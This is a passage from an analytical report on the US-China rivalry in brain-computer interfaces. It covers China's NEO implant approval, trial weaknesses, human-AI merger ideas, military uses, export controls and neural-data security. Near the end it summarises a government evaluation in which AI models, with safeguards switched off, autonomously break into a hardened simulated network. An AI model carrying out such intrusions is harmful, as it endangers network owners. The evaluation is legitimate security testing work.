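Paradromics published its article before the commission paper, in response to headlines that China had pulled ahead. It argues that NEO's eight contacts can support grasping but not full control of a robotic arm, which needs signals from individual neurons. It also notes that American regulators approved deep brain stimulators for illnesses such as Parkinson's decades ago, and that some newer implants record brain activity and respond to it. NEO is therefore the first approved implant to control an outside device by decoding a person's intentions, but not the first to record brain activity.

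The company makes the kind of implant it describes as superior, and it would profit from the quicker approval and payment it recommends. Some of its technical claims are also doubtful. It says NEO has up to 256 channels, although the device has eight contacts. It also calls American trials more rigorous, but Neuralink had 21 participants in January and Synchron's US trial had six, compared with 32 in Neuracle's trial, and none of these trials had a comparison group.

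Its main point still holds. In 2026 China led in approving a BCI and preparing to pay for it, while American groups led in reading detailed signals from the brain. Someone who mainly wants to hold a cup may be better off with a simpler implant, because they gain little from a thousand electrodes and may not want any in their brain. Someone who can't speak has more reason to wait for an American device.

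### The forecast of 2022

In *Neurotechnology and international security* (2022), Margaret Kosal and Joy Putney tried to predict whether the United States or China would adopt BCIs sooner for commercial and military use. Although China had started its national brain project later and with less money, they judged that other advantages made it more likely to adopt them first.

The commercial half of the forecast looks right so far. China was the first country to approve a long-term implant, and more Chinese companies are following. One, NeuroXess, registered a trial in July 2026 for patients much like Neuracle's, according to TrialX's *A Clinical Study of a Fully Implanted, Wireless and Functional BCI*. Martin Schüttler, co-founder of the competing German implant company CorTec, told The Debrief that China "is likely to win the race", though he expected young Chinese companies to run into difficulties.

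If patients have to pay $40,000 or more themselves, however, NEO could remain rare in China even after approval, and an American device that arrives two years later with Medicare coverage could overtake it. The number of people using implants at home in 2028 or 2030 will be a better test of the forecast than the date of one approval.

### Whether rivalry brought NEO sooner

Rivalry can't have produced the idea behind NEO in any simple way. Hong Bo's team at Tsinghua University proposed the design in 2013 and spent about ten years developing it and testing it in pigs, according to *Minimally invasive brain-computer interface may help those with tetraplegia restore hand functions* (Medical Xpress, 2024). The first patient received it in October 2023, three months before the government named BCIs a flagship product. Even the main trial started two months before the July 2025 policy.

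Government support probably made more difference at the final stage, regulatory review. Pandaily reports that NEO entered a special review channel for innovative devices in August 2024, but that Neuracle had not yet applied for approval in early December 2025, so the regulator took about three months at most. If the review had lasted 12 to 18 months, as NSCEB staff say an American one can, approval would have come between December 2026 and June 2027. By that comparison, the device was approved for Chinese patients roughly 9 to 15 months sooner.

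We can't credit all of that to competition with the United States. The special channel is open to innovative devices in general, and a country with millions of spinal injuries has its own reasons to want treatments quickly. But the 2025 policy aims at global rankings, and a regulator committed to that goal has an extra reason to be quick. Rivalry may therefore have brought NEO to patients some months earlier, though it contributed little to the decade of research that came before.

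There is no comparable example among American companies yet. They were developing implants long before NEO's approval, and no American patient has received one sooner because of that approval. If RAPID is extended to BCIs partly out of fear of China, that might be the first clear American benefit from the rivalry.

### Whether the regulator asked for too little

NEO's trial gives good evidence that the system works for a few months. People who have been unable to grasp for over a year rarely recover suddenly, so it is reasonable to compare participants' grasp with their earlier ability. A placebo group would have required opening people's skulls with no expected benefit to them.

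But the trial didn't show that patients needed the surgery. It compared each patient's hand in a powered glove with the same hand before the patient had the glove. Some patients might have controlled the glove just as well with a cap of scalp electrodes or a switch worked by the shoulder. A trial could have tested this without placebo surgery by giving a second group the glove with one of these devices to control it. Comparing the groups would also have shown how much of the 10.71-point improvement came from the implant and how much from months of practice.

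The safety evidence is even weaker. The trial reported no device-related harm among 32 people, but the true rate could still be as high as 9% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The reported result also excludes any surgical complications that doctors didn't blame on the device. Follow-up averaged five months, which provides little evidence about an implant meant to last for decades, particularly when NSCEB staff report that many BCIs fail after their first year. Neuracle's claim that the titanium case will last more than 20 years is based on accelerated aging tests in a laboratory, which can't show how the electrodes and surrounding tissue will behave.

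The regulator also had little time to wait for more data. If all 32 patients had reached the three-month check by early December, the last would have passed six months around the beginning of March, just before the approval. Neuralink plans to record harmful events in its first study for up to six years after surgery, according to Syfrah. The FDA may decide before then, since companies often continue follow-up after approval.

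Regulators have good reason to require less of NEO than of Neuralink's device. Avinash Singh, a BCI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, told IBTimes UK that Neuracle faced fewer regulatory constraints because its design carries less risk of bleeding, scarring and fading signals. The narrow group of approved patients also limits the danger. A regulator with no interest in competing with the United States might have accepted the same trial.

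So there is no clear evidence that rivalry lowered the standard. It is still reasonable to suspect that it did, because the regulator helped set the industry's targets and approved a permanent implant based on months of data. NeuroXess's trial also has no comparison group and follows participants for only six months. The case that competition is lowering the standard will be much stronger if later Chinese approvals allow even shorter trials or extend the same terms to electrodes inside the brain.

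### What follow-up would settle the question

Implants are hard to compare even when companies publish their results. Tu (2026) reviewed studies of implants inside the brain, on its surface and in its veins in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*. The review found that studies were small, sometimes counted the same patients twice, measured time at risk in different ways, often lost track of patients in the long term and rarely examined devices after removal. Tu proposes that every study collect the same small set of data from before surgery until the end of use, with extra checks for each type of implant and independent experts to judge the cause of any harm.

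For NEO, a few figures would be especially useful:

- how many of the 36 trial patients still use the device after two and five years, and for how many hours a week
- how many of the eight contacts still work, and how often the glove closes when it shouldn't
- every infection, bleed, seizure, repeat operation and removal, whether or not the company blames the device
- how patients with NEO compare with similar patients who get the same glove and training but control it without surgery

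If most patients still use NEO after five years and few have needed another operation, the quick approval will have given people years of help they would otherwise have missed. But if many have stopped using it because its signals faded or nobody would pay for repairs, a longer trial would have spared later patients an operation with little lasting benefit.

These results would show whether the approval was wise, but not whether rivalry influenced it. To study that, researchers could compare NEO with other high-risk implants that China approved through the same special channel, in fields not usually described as a race with the United States. If the regulator usually asks for a year of follow-up but accepted six months for BCIs of similar risk, competition is a likely reason. If six months is normal, China's general rules for devices explain NEO's early approval better than rivalry does.

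## Whether brain implants could help people keep up with AI

NEO and its American competitors restore abilities that patients have lost. Elon Musk founded Neuralink with the larger aim of linking healthy people so closely to computers that they wouldn't fall behind as AI advanced. If this worked, brain implants would be a kind of AI safety measure, and it would matter a good deal which country had the best ones.

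### Musk's reasoning

In a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk said that humans pushed gorillas and chimpanzees into small corners of the world after becoming much smarter than them, and that AI could do the same to people. He wanted people to live in symbiosis with AI instead, and to spread its intelligence widely so that governments and large companies wouldn't have a monopoly on it.

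Musk thinks the main obstacle is that people communicate so slowly. In a 2024 interview, he estimated that a person averages less than one bit per second over a whole day (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Computers can exchange trillions of bits per second, so he said that for an AI, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024). According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he told Chinese state television in September 2026 that people peak at about 100 bits per second, and that any technology that lets them communicate faster would improve the alignment between people and machines.

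In 2024, Musk hoped implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. Neuralink plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*.

Musk no longer seems to expect people to stay in control, with or without implants. *Elon Musk on AI* (Garcia, 2026) reports that in July he predicted AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that people would probably not be in control within ten. In October, on the podcast *The Builders*, he put his hopes in AI that seeks the truth and is curious enough about humanity to want to preserve it. By his timeline, healthy people would get their first implants only about a year before AI surpassed all humans combined.

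### Merge Labs

Sam Altman reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he called a merger of people and machines "probably our best-case scenario", because he expected two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict. He used the term loosely, to cover both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought smartphones had already begun the process. A critic replies in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* that Altman's good outcome would itself mean the end of the human species.

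Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". This aim is more modest than Musk's because it doesn't include keeping AI under control. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that such a device is "equally important as AGI itself" because it would make AI meaningful to people.

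Merge Labs wants to raise the bandwidth of BCIs "by several orders of magnitude", according to its launch announcement quoted in Tom's Hardware, and to make them much less invasive. Its founders chose ultrasound because it can reach many centimeters into the brain and show details about a tenth of a millimeter across. The company hopes to add proteins to nerve cells to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. No gene therapy can yet spread such proteins widely enough through a human brain, and Blania expects the work to take many years.

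### How many bits people produce

In a 2024 paper, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behavior conveys about 10 bits per second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains that this rate is the number of possible outcomes a person rules out each second, converted to bits. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed doesn't. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English carries only about one bit per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second.

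The information rate of speech is harder to measure. It is about 39 bits per second if researchers count sounds and about 13 if they count words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) explains that the higher figure is about the same in all 17 languages studied because languages spoken faster carry less information per syllable.

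The table counts 5 bits per word, the same rate as for typing.

| Channel | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Neuralink's first recipient, moving a cursor (2024) | About 50 correct clicks a minute on a grid of 900 squares | 8 |
| Implant inside the brain, decoding attempted speech (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5 |
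| Implant on the brain surface, decoding attempted speech (2023) | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |

Both speech implants got about a quarter of the words wrong, so their true rates were lower. Neuralink's engineers reached about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse. Even if newer implants have doubled these rates, they are only about as fast as a healthy person talking.

For a paralyzed person this is a huge improvement. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance, describes how Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth. But Musk's argument is about people who can already type and talk.

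### Whether the limit is in the hands or the head

If people think much faster than they can speak or type, a better output channel would let them communicate more of their thoughts. *Living Together* (2017) quantifies this intuition. A computer that performs 10 billion operations a second can send about a billion bits a second, or roughly a tenth of what it computes. A brain may perform a billion billion operations a second but communicates only about 100 bits a second.

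Most of that computation, though, keeps the body balanced, recognizes faces and moves the fingers to the right keys, rather than forming a message. Zheng and Meister found similarly low rates in typing, perception and memory, which use very different muscles and senses. If slow fingers were the limit, people should be much faster at tasks that hardly involve them. The result suggests that the limit is mostly how quickly people make deliberate choices.

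Two neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information. They may be right, and a richer link to the brain's movement areas could make a robotic arm far more agile. But someone who wants to stay in control of an AI has to judge deliberately what it is doing. Jiang concedes that people may have a faster inner stream of plans that today's measurements miss, though nobody has shown how large it is.

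Adding more electrodes wouldn't necessarily let people communicate faster. A chip described in Columbia Engineering's *Silicon Chips on the Brain* (2025) can send about 100 million bits per second out of the skull, ten million times the information rate of human behavior, but most of this is raw signal rather than anything the person wants to express. An implant may also detect a word that the person considered and rejected. Jiang argues that a signal counts as communication only when the person has recognized and confirmed it, and confirming takes time.

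### What a faster channel would change

Suppose someone spends an hour supervising AI agents: 10 minutes typing instructions, 30 reading the results and 20 deciding what to do next. An implant that made the typing instantaneous would cut the hour to 50 minutes, so the person could do 20% more work in the same time. Raising the implant's speed from 1,000 bits per second to a million would save almost no more time. If the amount of AI work that needs checking doubled every year, that growth would cancel out the gain in about three months.

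Musk's own comparison has a similar problem. If an AI communicates at a trillion bits per second and a person at 100, the AI is ten billion times faster. If an implant raised the person's rate to a million bits per second, the AI would still be a million times faster. So if the size of the gap makes people irrelevant, the implant he hopes for wouldn't prevent that.

His claim about alignment is more plausible, but it has limits, as the usual training method shows. People choose the better of two answers, and each choice gives the model at most one bit of information. Reading the answers may take minutes, while clicking takes a moment, so a faster way to click would hardly help. An implant would help if it could pick up something the click leaves out, such as how sure the person was, and if that made the model behave better.

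Brain implants could also make people faster while reducing their control. OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy brain signals. Such a system can turn a vague intention into a detailed plan within seconds, but the AI will have chosen most of the details. The person gains speed by leaving more decisions to the AI, which people can already do with a chatbot.

### Bostrom's objections

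The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against brain implants as a route to superhuman intelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), two years before Musk founded Neuralink. He thought the surgical risks, such as infection and bleeding, were acceptable for sick people but hard to justify for healthy ones. Less invasive implants partly address this objection, though they usually pick up less detail. Merge Labs hopes to avoid surgery eventually.

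Bostrom also pointed out that healthy people can already get most of the benefits of brain implants with their eyes and hands. The eye sends the brain almost 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specializes in interpreting them. Musk can reply that he is mainly worried about output, where people have nothing as fast as the eye. This is a fair reply to Bostrom, but Zheng and Meister's estimate weakens it.

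A deeper objection is that sending more data into a brain won't make it think faster unless the rest of the brain improves too. An upgrade that extensive would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, which wouldn't need to be inside a person. Supporters of merging would reply that they want people to be part of whatever comes next. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". That is a reason someone might want to merge, but it doesn't show that the human half would contribute anything. In chess, people working with programs once beat programs playing alone, but the programs became so strong that human advice was no longer much use.

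Finally, Bostrom doubted that people could download knowledge or send each other thoughts, since every brain stores ideas in its own way. A brain might learn to understand signals from an implant, as a baby's brain learns to understand signals from its eyes, but Bostrom answered that the same signals could appear on a screen instead.

AI has weakened this last objection when it comes to reading from the brain. In 2023 researchers in Texas used a language model and brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined, after training the system on each person for many hours. Writing into the brain is still much harder. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose skill depends on the shape of the hands, the strength of the muscles and years of corrected mistakes. Copying the pattern of activity from one brain to another would not transfer all of these.

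### What CSET counted in China

Some American analysts believe China is already trying to merge people with machines. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, a study from CSET and King's College London, looked for evidence of this in Chinese papers and patents.

The team began with 1,562 papers on BCIs from 2020 to 2022. Two experts independently judged whether each paper showed "current or potential use" for enhancing thinking beyond restoring lost abilities, and agreed that 106 did. The team added 35 papers from other sources, then searched the relevant papers' references and their authors' other work for more. After several rounds of checking, it had 663 papers and 114 patents.

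Hannas and colleagues concluded that Chinese work was about as sophisticated as American and British work, and that it put China in a position to achieve the merger. Chinese institutions had produced about 84% of the papers without foreign partners. The study also quotes Gao Xiaorong, a BCI researcher at Tsinghua University, who said in 2023 that people would interact with superintelligence through BCIs.

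The count doesn't measure what share of Chinese research aims at enhancement. A paper could qualify because of a potential use, so a great deal of ordinary medical and engineering research could be included. The experts agreed on only 7% of the papers in the first search, and the total grew because the team kept following leads from the relevant ones. The team didn't assemble a matching set of American papers, so the comparison between the countries rests on the experts' general knowledge.

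The experts themselves were also cautious. Most of the research used electrodes on the scalp. Older methods of this kind extracted at most tens of bits per minute, and newer ones were at least ten times faster, which could still mean only a few bits per second. Max Riesenhuber, a Georgetown neuroscientist, called drones flown with such devices "gimmicks" because hand controls work much better. Jennifer Wang, the other expert, found typing Chinese by brain signals too slow for healthy people. But Riesenhuber expected China to develop minimally invasive, high-bandwidth implants in the near future, with data rates above what people can achieve by hand. NEO, which China approved two years later, falls far short of that.

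Hannas and colleagues also say that Chinese guidelines from February 2024 unambiguously state that enhancement is a goal, but the passages they quote only define "augmentative" BCIs as one of five types of research. China may well want to enhance healthy people, but a definition is weak evidence of a national program to do so.

### Brain recordings as training data

BCIs might also affect the AI race by supplying data. NSCEB staff write that brain data could train the next generation of AI models and that treating it as a strategic resource could bring enormous advantages. They cite no experiment in which brain recordings improved a leading model.

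Smaller experiments give the idea some support. In 2019 researchers trained an image-recognition program to resemble activity in the visual cortex of mice, and it coped better with noisy pictures. In 2024 another team adjusted speech models using brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models got somewhat better at tasks that depend on meaning. Both teams worked with systems far smaller than today's frontier models, so we don't know whether models that large would also benefit.

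Brain recordings also can't match the quantity of deliberately expressed information available in text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 60 trillion characters. At one bit per character, that is 60 trillion bits. A person who produced 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day would need about 285,000 years to produce that much.

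Raw recordings are much larger. An implant with 1,024 electrodes that takes 20,000 ten-bit readings a second from each one produces about 200 million bits per second. These recordings could be valuable for training AI if they contain something that text lacks, such as signs of doubt or the steps someone takes to solve a problem. Researchers could test this by training two identical models on the same text, then adding brain recordings to one and spending the same amount on extra human ratings for the other. Unless the model trained on recordings did better, a country with more neural data would have better BCIs but not necessarily better AI.

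NSCEB staff add that China has no privacy or security rules specific to neural data to slow it down. That would be an advantage in AI only if the data proved useful. Meanwhile, looser rules would expose people's brain recordings for a speculative benefit.

### Whether a contest in enhancement follows

Hannas and colleagues think enhancement could give early adopters a strategic advantage. A national contest would make sense only if implants made healthy people much more capable than the same people using AI through a screen and a microphone, and if other countries could not soon buy or copy the devices. Neither condition holds today. A company whose staff work 20% faster has a useful advantage, but that kind of advantage spreads through ordinary trade. This argument does not cover the military, which might value smaller gains in reaction time.

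As with AI, governments could still start such a contest because each believes the other has begun. American analysts quote Chinese scientists on merging with machines, and Chinese state television shows Musk talking about the same idea. If officials took these ambitions as evidence that the technology works, they might press regulators to allow implants in healthy people before anyone had shown that the benefits justify the surgery.

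Competition is more likely to begin with headbands that monitor people. Riesenhuber thought scalp recordings already carried enough information to detect attention, fatigue or mood, and a surprising number of the Chinese papers were about detecting emotions. Chinese schools tried headbands that measured pupils' concentration, but stopped after media criticism. An employer or school that feared falling behind might want to bring them back. The headbands would make people easier to supervise, but wouldn't help them keep up with AI.

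## Military and security uses of AI and neural interfaces

Armed forces may want brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) even if office workers don't, because a small gain in speed or attention can matter in combat. American and Chinese officials both describe BCIs as a military technology. But researchers have so far shown little that a soldier could use, while AI models can already break into hardened computer networks.

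### Flying simulated aircraft

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded much of the work on controlling machines by thought. In 2015 a paralyzed woman with a brain implant steered a virtual F-35 fighter. Three years later DARPA announced that a user could command three types of aircraft at once. These aircraft were simulated, although the headline of Defense One's *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* (2018) suggested that the swarm was real. Real drones seem to have been harder to control. The National Interest's *The U.S. Military Is Working on Mind-Control for Drones* reported that a user could only "vaguely communicate" with one at a time.

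In the largest projections for brain-controlled drones, software does most of the flying. The drone researcher Panagiotis Artemiadis told Fortune (2017) that brain control could scale to hundreds of thousands of drones, as long as a central controller passed on the commands. The person would direct only the group as a whole, for example by choosing its formation. Choosing one of 16 formations takes 4 bits, or half a second at the 8 bits per second that Neuralink's first recipient reached. Choosing one of 16 courses separately for each of 100 drones would take 400 bits, or 50 seconds.

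A large swarm needs drones that can fly themselves, and an operator could command such drones just as well with a button as with a brain-computer interface (BCI). A BCI also wouldn't keep a human in control of each attack, because software would still determine most of what each drone did.

### Where "the speed of thought" comes from

NSCEB staff wrote in September 2026 that countries could use BCIs to control drone swarms "at the speed of thought". Their footnote cites a 2019 magazine article and a 2025 International Committee of the Red Cross blog post about whether BCIs can comply with the laws of war, but it doesn't cite any test with drones.

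The phrase in MIT Technology Review's *The US military is trying to read minds* (2019) came from Al Emondi, who directed DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) program. He was explaining the purpose of devices that N3 hadn't yet built. The article opens with three graduate students using a modified 3D printer frame to stimulate a slice of mouse brain. Seven years later, the staff paper repeats the aim but gives no evidence that anyone has achieved it.

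DARPA's N3 program funded research into ways to read and stimulate the brains of healthy soldiers without surgery. Six teams tried combinations of magnetic fields, electric fields, ultrasound and light, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*. DARPA wanted a device that could exchange signals with at least 16 places in the brain and complete a round trip in 50 milliseconds.

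But deciding takes most of the time, as it does when supervising AI agents. If an operator needs three seconds to judge whether a vehicle is an ambulance, saving a tenth of a second on the response makes the task only about 3% faster. The benefit would be larger for reflexes, such as dodging a missile, but computers already handle many of those automatically.

In 2021 the US Commerce Department estimated that roughly 15 to 30% of people have brain signals too weak to operate a BCI, though it expected better software and sensors to help. An army that relied on BCIs might have to choose its operators partly by the strength of their brain signals.

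### Monitoring attention

Detecting fatigue with a BCI is easier than flying a drone with one. Military researchers in several countries are studying BCIs as a way to limit the effects of stress and tiredness, according to *Emerging Threats to Neurotechnology*, a report from the security company Recorded Future. The nearest practical example is civilian, and was described in The Cipher Brief by Putney, who later wrote the 2022 forecast of BCI adoption with Margaret Kosal. Chinese state companies that run trains and power plants had used headsets to check whether workers were attentive or awake. American companies advertised similar products, but she found no reports of employers requiring them.

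Putney thought the headsets probably worked poorly, because scalp signals are hard to interpret. False alarms are especially a problem when lapses are rare. Suppose a guard's attention lapses in 10 minutes out of 1,000, and a headset detects 9 of those lapses but gives a false alarm in 5% of the other minutes. Only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms will be real. A commander who acted on every alarm would keep relieving alert guards, but would miss the real lapses by learning to ignore the alarms.

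Headsets could be useful for triggering a response that does little harm if it is mistaken, such as a beep that wakes a driver. They would be much less suitable for deciding whom to punish or which soldier is fit to fight.

### "Purported brain-control weaponry"

The strongest official American accusation about Chinese military BCIs dates from December 2021, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security blacklisted China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes. In the rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the bureau wrote that they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry". Exporters now need a license to send them anything that US export rules cover, and the bureau refuses these licenses by default.

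The bureau never explained the phrase, as Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities* noted at the time. It could mean a weapon that someone steers with brain signals or one that acts on an enemy's brain, which would be very different threats. A senior US official listed brain-machine interfaces, gene editing and human performance enhancement among the future military applications that China was trying to develop, according to CCAS's summary of a Financial Times report.

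The government can list an organization if it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the organization threatens American security interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't have to prove that a weapon exists. The 11 institutes cover subjects such as blood transfusion, toxicology and veterinary research, and none has a name that mentions the brain. The bureau may have had good secret evidence, and publishing it could have exposed an informant. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether "brain-control weaponry" was a laboratory project, an ambition or a misunderstanding.

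Putney's evidence about China's intentions is mostly rhetorical. In 2017 the head of the Chinese military's science and technology commission called a hybrid of human and machine intelligence the highest form of future intelligence, and a leader of the civilian China Brain Project used similar language. She argued that this shared purpose would help China's armed forces adopt BCIs sooner. That may be right, but the US military has described ambitions at least as large. A US Army study listed better sight and hearing, exoskeletons that move a soldier's muscles, direct control of weapons and communication between brains. A Chinese analyst reading such statements could easily conclude that the United States was far ahead in a race to combine humans with machines.

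Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* reports that Plexon, a Texas company, shipped the academy eight neural recording systems worth about $180,000 between February 2022 and August 2023, after the listing. The systems record individual nerve cells through electrodes in animals' brains. Plexon agreed in August 2026 to a $1.7 million penalty, which the bureau will waive after five years if the company passes an outside audit and commits no more violations.

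A Chinese military institution was buying equipment for brain research, but many university laboratories use the same kind of equipment, and the purchase doesn't show what the experiments were for. Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine* objects to the bureau calling the system a brain-machine interface, because the bureau describes BCIs as carrying signals both ways and Plexon's product only records. By that strict definition, China's NEO implant wouldn't count as a BCI either. The label didn't affect the penalty, because Plexon needed a license whatever the product was called.

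### Eight years without an export rule

The US government has considered special export controls on BCIs since November 2018, when it listed them among emerging technologies that might be essential to national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked in its *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021) whether BCIs could give any country a "qualitative military or intelligence advantage". The government held a conference on the subject in February 2023, but by August 2026 it still had no final rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 million penalty for export violations* (2026). Officials sent a broader rule on critical technologies to the White House for review in June, but the summary in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) doesn't mention BCIs.

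Companies have mostly opposed controls. At the 2023 conference, implant makers called military uses a distant prospect and said they relied on foreign suppliers, investors and researchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brain-implant companies balk at moves to regulate their nascent tech* (2023). Matt Angle, who heads Paradromics, asked for "a little more carrot" and less stick. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer Tech, BIS Hears* (2022) reports that Blackrock, another American developer, stressed how much its devices could help disabled people.

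These companies want to sell their products, but some of their objections are convincing. The law requires the government to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would hold back American developers, and whether controls would stop the technology from spreading. China already makes an approved implant, so American controls couldn't deny it that kind of device. Controls might be more useful for a component that only American companies can make, such as an unusually dense electrode array. One company warned in 2018 that controls on American satellites had driven business abroad, and controls that allies don't share could do the same to the BCI industry.

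While the export rule stalled, the Treasury proposed on October 22, 2026 to bar Americans from most new private investments in Chinese companies that develop or produce BCIs. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) explains that the ban would cover implants, headsets and their software, with no minimum technical ability and no exception for civilian products. It would therefore apply even to a company that makes headbands to help people sleep. The same proposal would restrict investment in Chinese quantum sensors only if they are intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use.

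Americans could still buy publicly traded shares and sign supply contracts. The effect on China's industry may be modest, because its BCI companies already raise large sums. They raised about $1.08 billion in the first half of 2026 (Kovalev, 2026, *Brain-computer interfaces in China*), more than the $932 million that American start-ups raised from January to mid-November. The Treasury is taking comments until December 7, but none of its questions is specifically about BCIs. A narrower rule aimed at companies that work for the Chinese military would fit the evidence better, though investors might struggle to identify those companies.

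### What a foreign government could do with brain recordings

Stolen medical data already has many uses in espionage. Recorded Future says hackers linked to the Chinese government have a long history of mass data theft. Its examples include the 2015 breach of the American health insurer Anthem, which affected nearly 80 million people, and the 2018 theft of 1.5 million Singaporean patients' records. It says Chinese espionage has become more selective in recent years, but expects neural data to become a target too, both for intelligence and for training AI. The company sells protection against such threats, so its forecasts deserve some caution.

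The value of a recording depends on what the device can pick up. NEO's eight contacts sit above the area that controls the hand, so a thief would learn when a patient tried to grasp something. The patient's name, diagnosis and address would usually be more useful to the thief. The output of a speech implant is much more sensitive because it includes everything the person chooses to say through it, so intercepting it is like tapping a telephone. Large collections of recordings might also help a company build better decoders.

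Consumer products could expose many more people's data. About 20 Chinese companies sell wearable BCIs, from sleep aids to gaming headsets, according to the Hindustan Times' *China wants to get inside your head*. Kosal and Putney warned in 2022 that citizens of countries slow to adopt BCIs would end up using foreign devices, which puts their data at risk. One Chinese company, BrainCo, recently won US Food and Drug Administration approval for a bionic hand that reads nerve and muscle signals, according to The Indian Express' *What is BrainCo, the Chinese startup taking on Neuralink*.

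The United States, like China, has no national rules specifically for neural data. Several American states protect it, but the federal health privacy law often doesn't cover consumer headsets. In September 2025, three senators introduced the MIND Act, which would only order a year-long study, according to Neurotech Reports' *government strategy is shaping the global brain computer interface race*. A Justice Department rule in force since 2025 restricts bulk transfers of Americans' health and biometric data to China.

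China has a general privacy law with extra protection for health data, and it issued ethics guidelines for BCI research in 2024. These rules restrain companies more than they restrain the state, since a 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support intelligence work. An American patient therefore has good reason to ask where a device sends its recordings. Strong limits on data collection would protect people from both foreign spies and domestic companies, whereas weaker American rules wouldn't solve the problem.

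### How someone could attack an implant

An implant works as part of a chain that may include a wireless link, a computer, an app and the manufacturer's servers. An attacker doesn't need to reach the electrodes to do harm. Recorded Future describes several related incidents, none of which involved a brain implant:

| Target | What an attacker could do | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| The device or its wireless link | Disable it or falsify its signals | Researchers found a flaw in a consumer brain-wave monitor that would let attackers disrupt its readings remotely |
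| The app or online storage | Steal or alter recordings | A neuroscience company reported a breach affecting its app for people who want to drink less |
| The manufacturer's own computers | Interrupt supplies and support | An attack on the medical company Stryker delayed some operations |

The harm from a hacked implant would depend on what the implant does. If it only records, an attacker might silence a person's synthetic voice, stop a robotic glove from opening or steal private messages. A false command to a wheelchair could injure someone. If the implant stimulates the brain, an attacker could also change its settings to cause pain or a seizure, or to stop a treatment.

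An attack on one patient's wireless link usually requires the attacker to be nearby, while an attack through a manufacturer's software updates could reach every patient at once. Manufacturers can reduce the danger by making devices reject unauthorized updates, limiting stimulation in hardware and giving patients a way to switch the system off. These precautions take time to design and test, and building them in before surgery is easier than replacing implanted hardware. The Commerce Department asked in 2021 whether BCIs needed security standards before they became widely available. Now that the first commercial patient is using NEO, that question has become more pressing than whether to control exports.

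### AI models that break into networks

The evidence about AI's military uses is much stronger. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest simulated company network. The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of it without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

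The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. But at that price, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for $168,000, so even a low success rate could get them into a few.

The pace of progress also matters to the rivalry with China. In April a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never beat the hardest network. If Chinese open-weight models stay four to seven months behind at hacking, anyone may be able to download one with similar abilities around the middle of 2027. By then, the American lead would have given defenders about half a year to use the better models to find and fix weaknesses.

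That supports the case for a lead, but only if companies and governments use the time to fix security flaws. It also shows that a national lead offers limited protection against hacking, because once such a model is public, criminals and small states can use it too, whichever country developed one first.

### What the companies withheld about cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had each separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and gives no methods. The companies told the US government first. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

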